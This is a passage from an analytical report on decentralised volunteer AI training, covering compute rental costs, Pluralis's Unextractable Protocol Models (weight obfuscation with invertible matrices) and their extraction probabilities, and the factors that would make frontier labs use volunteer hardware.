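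The participants may have owned their chips or rented them more cheaply before prices rose, and the actual payments depended on the value of the cryptocurrency. But a network that paid market rents would have spent two to four times as much as a laboratory with a rented cluster. Part of the gap arises because B200s are expensive for the amount of computation they do. The rest comes from the network's lower efficiency and the many submitted updates it left unused.

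Rising rental prices also make chip owners harder to keep. According to the Korean report, the rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month because companies could not get enough newer chips. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 per cent from October. If the value of the cryptocurrency doesn't keep up with rents, participants who want to earn money have a good reason to leave.

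### Unextractable Protocol Models

Pluralis wants to pay contributors from the income a model earns after training. The model would run only on the network, which would charge customers and share the money among the contributors. The plan fails if one participant obtains all the weights, because that participant can then offer the same model more cheaply.

Splitting the model into stages is not enough to prevent this. A patient attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. Suppose the attacker controls a share p of the nodes, the model has S stages with R copies of each, and the network assigns nodes at random at each of n time steps. The chance of collecting everything is

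(1 − (1 − p)^(R × n))^S

With 0.1 per cent of the nodes, ten stages and ten copies, this is above 99.9 per cent after 1,000 steps.

Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) to make stages collected at different times useless together. Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. At regular intervals, the network picks a random invertible matrix M and changes both:

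new V = V × M

new U = M⁻¹ × U

M and its inverse M⁻¹ cancel out when data passes through the two stages, so the model gives the same output as before. The nodes then delete M.

The same trick works with ordinary numbers. If V is 6 and U is 5, their product is 30. Multiplying V by M = 2 and dividing U by 2 gives 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. If M = 5 at the next change, V becomes 60 and U becomes 0.5. An attacker who copied V when it was 12 and U when it was 0.5 gets a product of 6 instead of 30. Real weights are matrices with thousands of rows and columns, so the attacker cannot simply guess the missing factor.

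A participant sees M during a change and can use it to convert weights from one time step to the next. To collect a working model, the attacker therefore needs every stage within three consecutive steps. For transformers, the usual design of language models, the chance is approximately

(n − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

In the same example, it falls to less than one in a trillion.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two public models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, perplexity rose by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk solved this. With a change every 30 seconds, the models took 3 per cent longer to produce answers. During training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the training time, and three GPT-2 models ended with almost the same loss as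 they did without the method.

An attacker could also collect mismatched stages and train them until they worked together. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. Long and colleagues argue that for a very large model, even 10 per cent would be too much for most attackers.

These results are promising, but the tests took place on single machines with small models. They did not include attacks that use timing or other clues from a real network. There are several further obstacles:

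- The protection is much weaker in a small network. With seven stages and 15 copies of each, about the size of Pluralis-8B, the exact version of the formula gives an attacker with 5 per cent of the nodes a 48 per cent chance of seeing every stage in any three steps. Keeping each node in one stage, as Long and colleagues propose, would lower this.
- If the same text passes through the model at two different times, an attacker can compare the activations and may be able to calculate the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent.
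- The training method requires an optimiser that doesn't keep averages of squared gradients. The tests used Muon, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW.
- The matrices take up bandwidth. For a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, sending one every 30 seconds would need 28 megabits per second, compared with about 40 for the compressed activations and gradients. Less frequent changes would reduce this.

UPMs also make a model harder to control. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would prevent some safety tests and could protect people who run harmful services. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour.

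The method has little to offer an ordinary commercial laboratory. It keeps the weights from every participant, including the company that organises the run, and it does not hide the code or data. The income it would protect for contributors doesn't exist yet, and to earn it the network would need customers who preferred its model to free ones and to better ones from large companies.

### What companies have said and what analysts infer

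Companies have said much more publicly about their need for electricity than about their views on volunteers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Microsoft and Google have written about training across several sites, but only on their own hardware.

Epoch AI infers that frontier companies do not train over the internet because they can build more efficient data centres, and from the same reasoning it expects smaller companies to continue to lead this kind of training. Published prices and measurements support the arguments about cost and speed. The arguments about secrecy, liability and unreliable volunteers are plausible, but no laboratory has confirmed that they influenced its decision.

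### What would change the calculation

A shortage of power would first lead companies to build at more sites of their own, as Epoch AI expects. Volunteers could add little because 280,000 home machines drawing half a kilowatt each would use 140 megawatts, while each gas power plant in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

A shortage of chips could help more, because home graphics cards are already in people's computers. If an RTX PRO 6000 rented at $1.42 an hour does twice the work of the average contributed machine, it would cost less than an H100 for the same work once the H100's rent rose above about $4.80 an hour. But a shortage would probably raise the smaller card's rent too. Higher rents would make volunteers more valuable to a laboratory if they kept contributing, though those who cared about money would have better offers elsewhere.

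Cheaper idle hardware would change the result. The types of card that contributors used already rent, at the lowest advertised prices, for less than the 44 cents' worth of H100 time that the average contributed machine replaced. If owners offered hundreds of thousands of cards at those prices, a laboratory could save money by using them for suitable work, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning with a public model.

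Legal limits on the size of data centres would give companies little reason to use volunteers, because a company could connect several small data centres and the links would be a minor expense. Volunteers' machines would become attractive only if the law limited how much computing power one company could own, and regulators would then have to decide whether those machines counted towards the limit.

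A government or foundation could fund runs that no company would find profitable. It could pay for the reliable machines and staff that a volunteer run needs, and publish the model. Renting H100s would cost less, so it would need another reason to involve volunteers. One reason could be to train on private data. Kryś and colleagues suggest that countries could train a model together while each keeps its data within its own borders.
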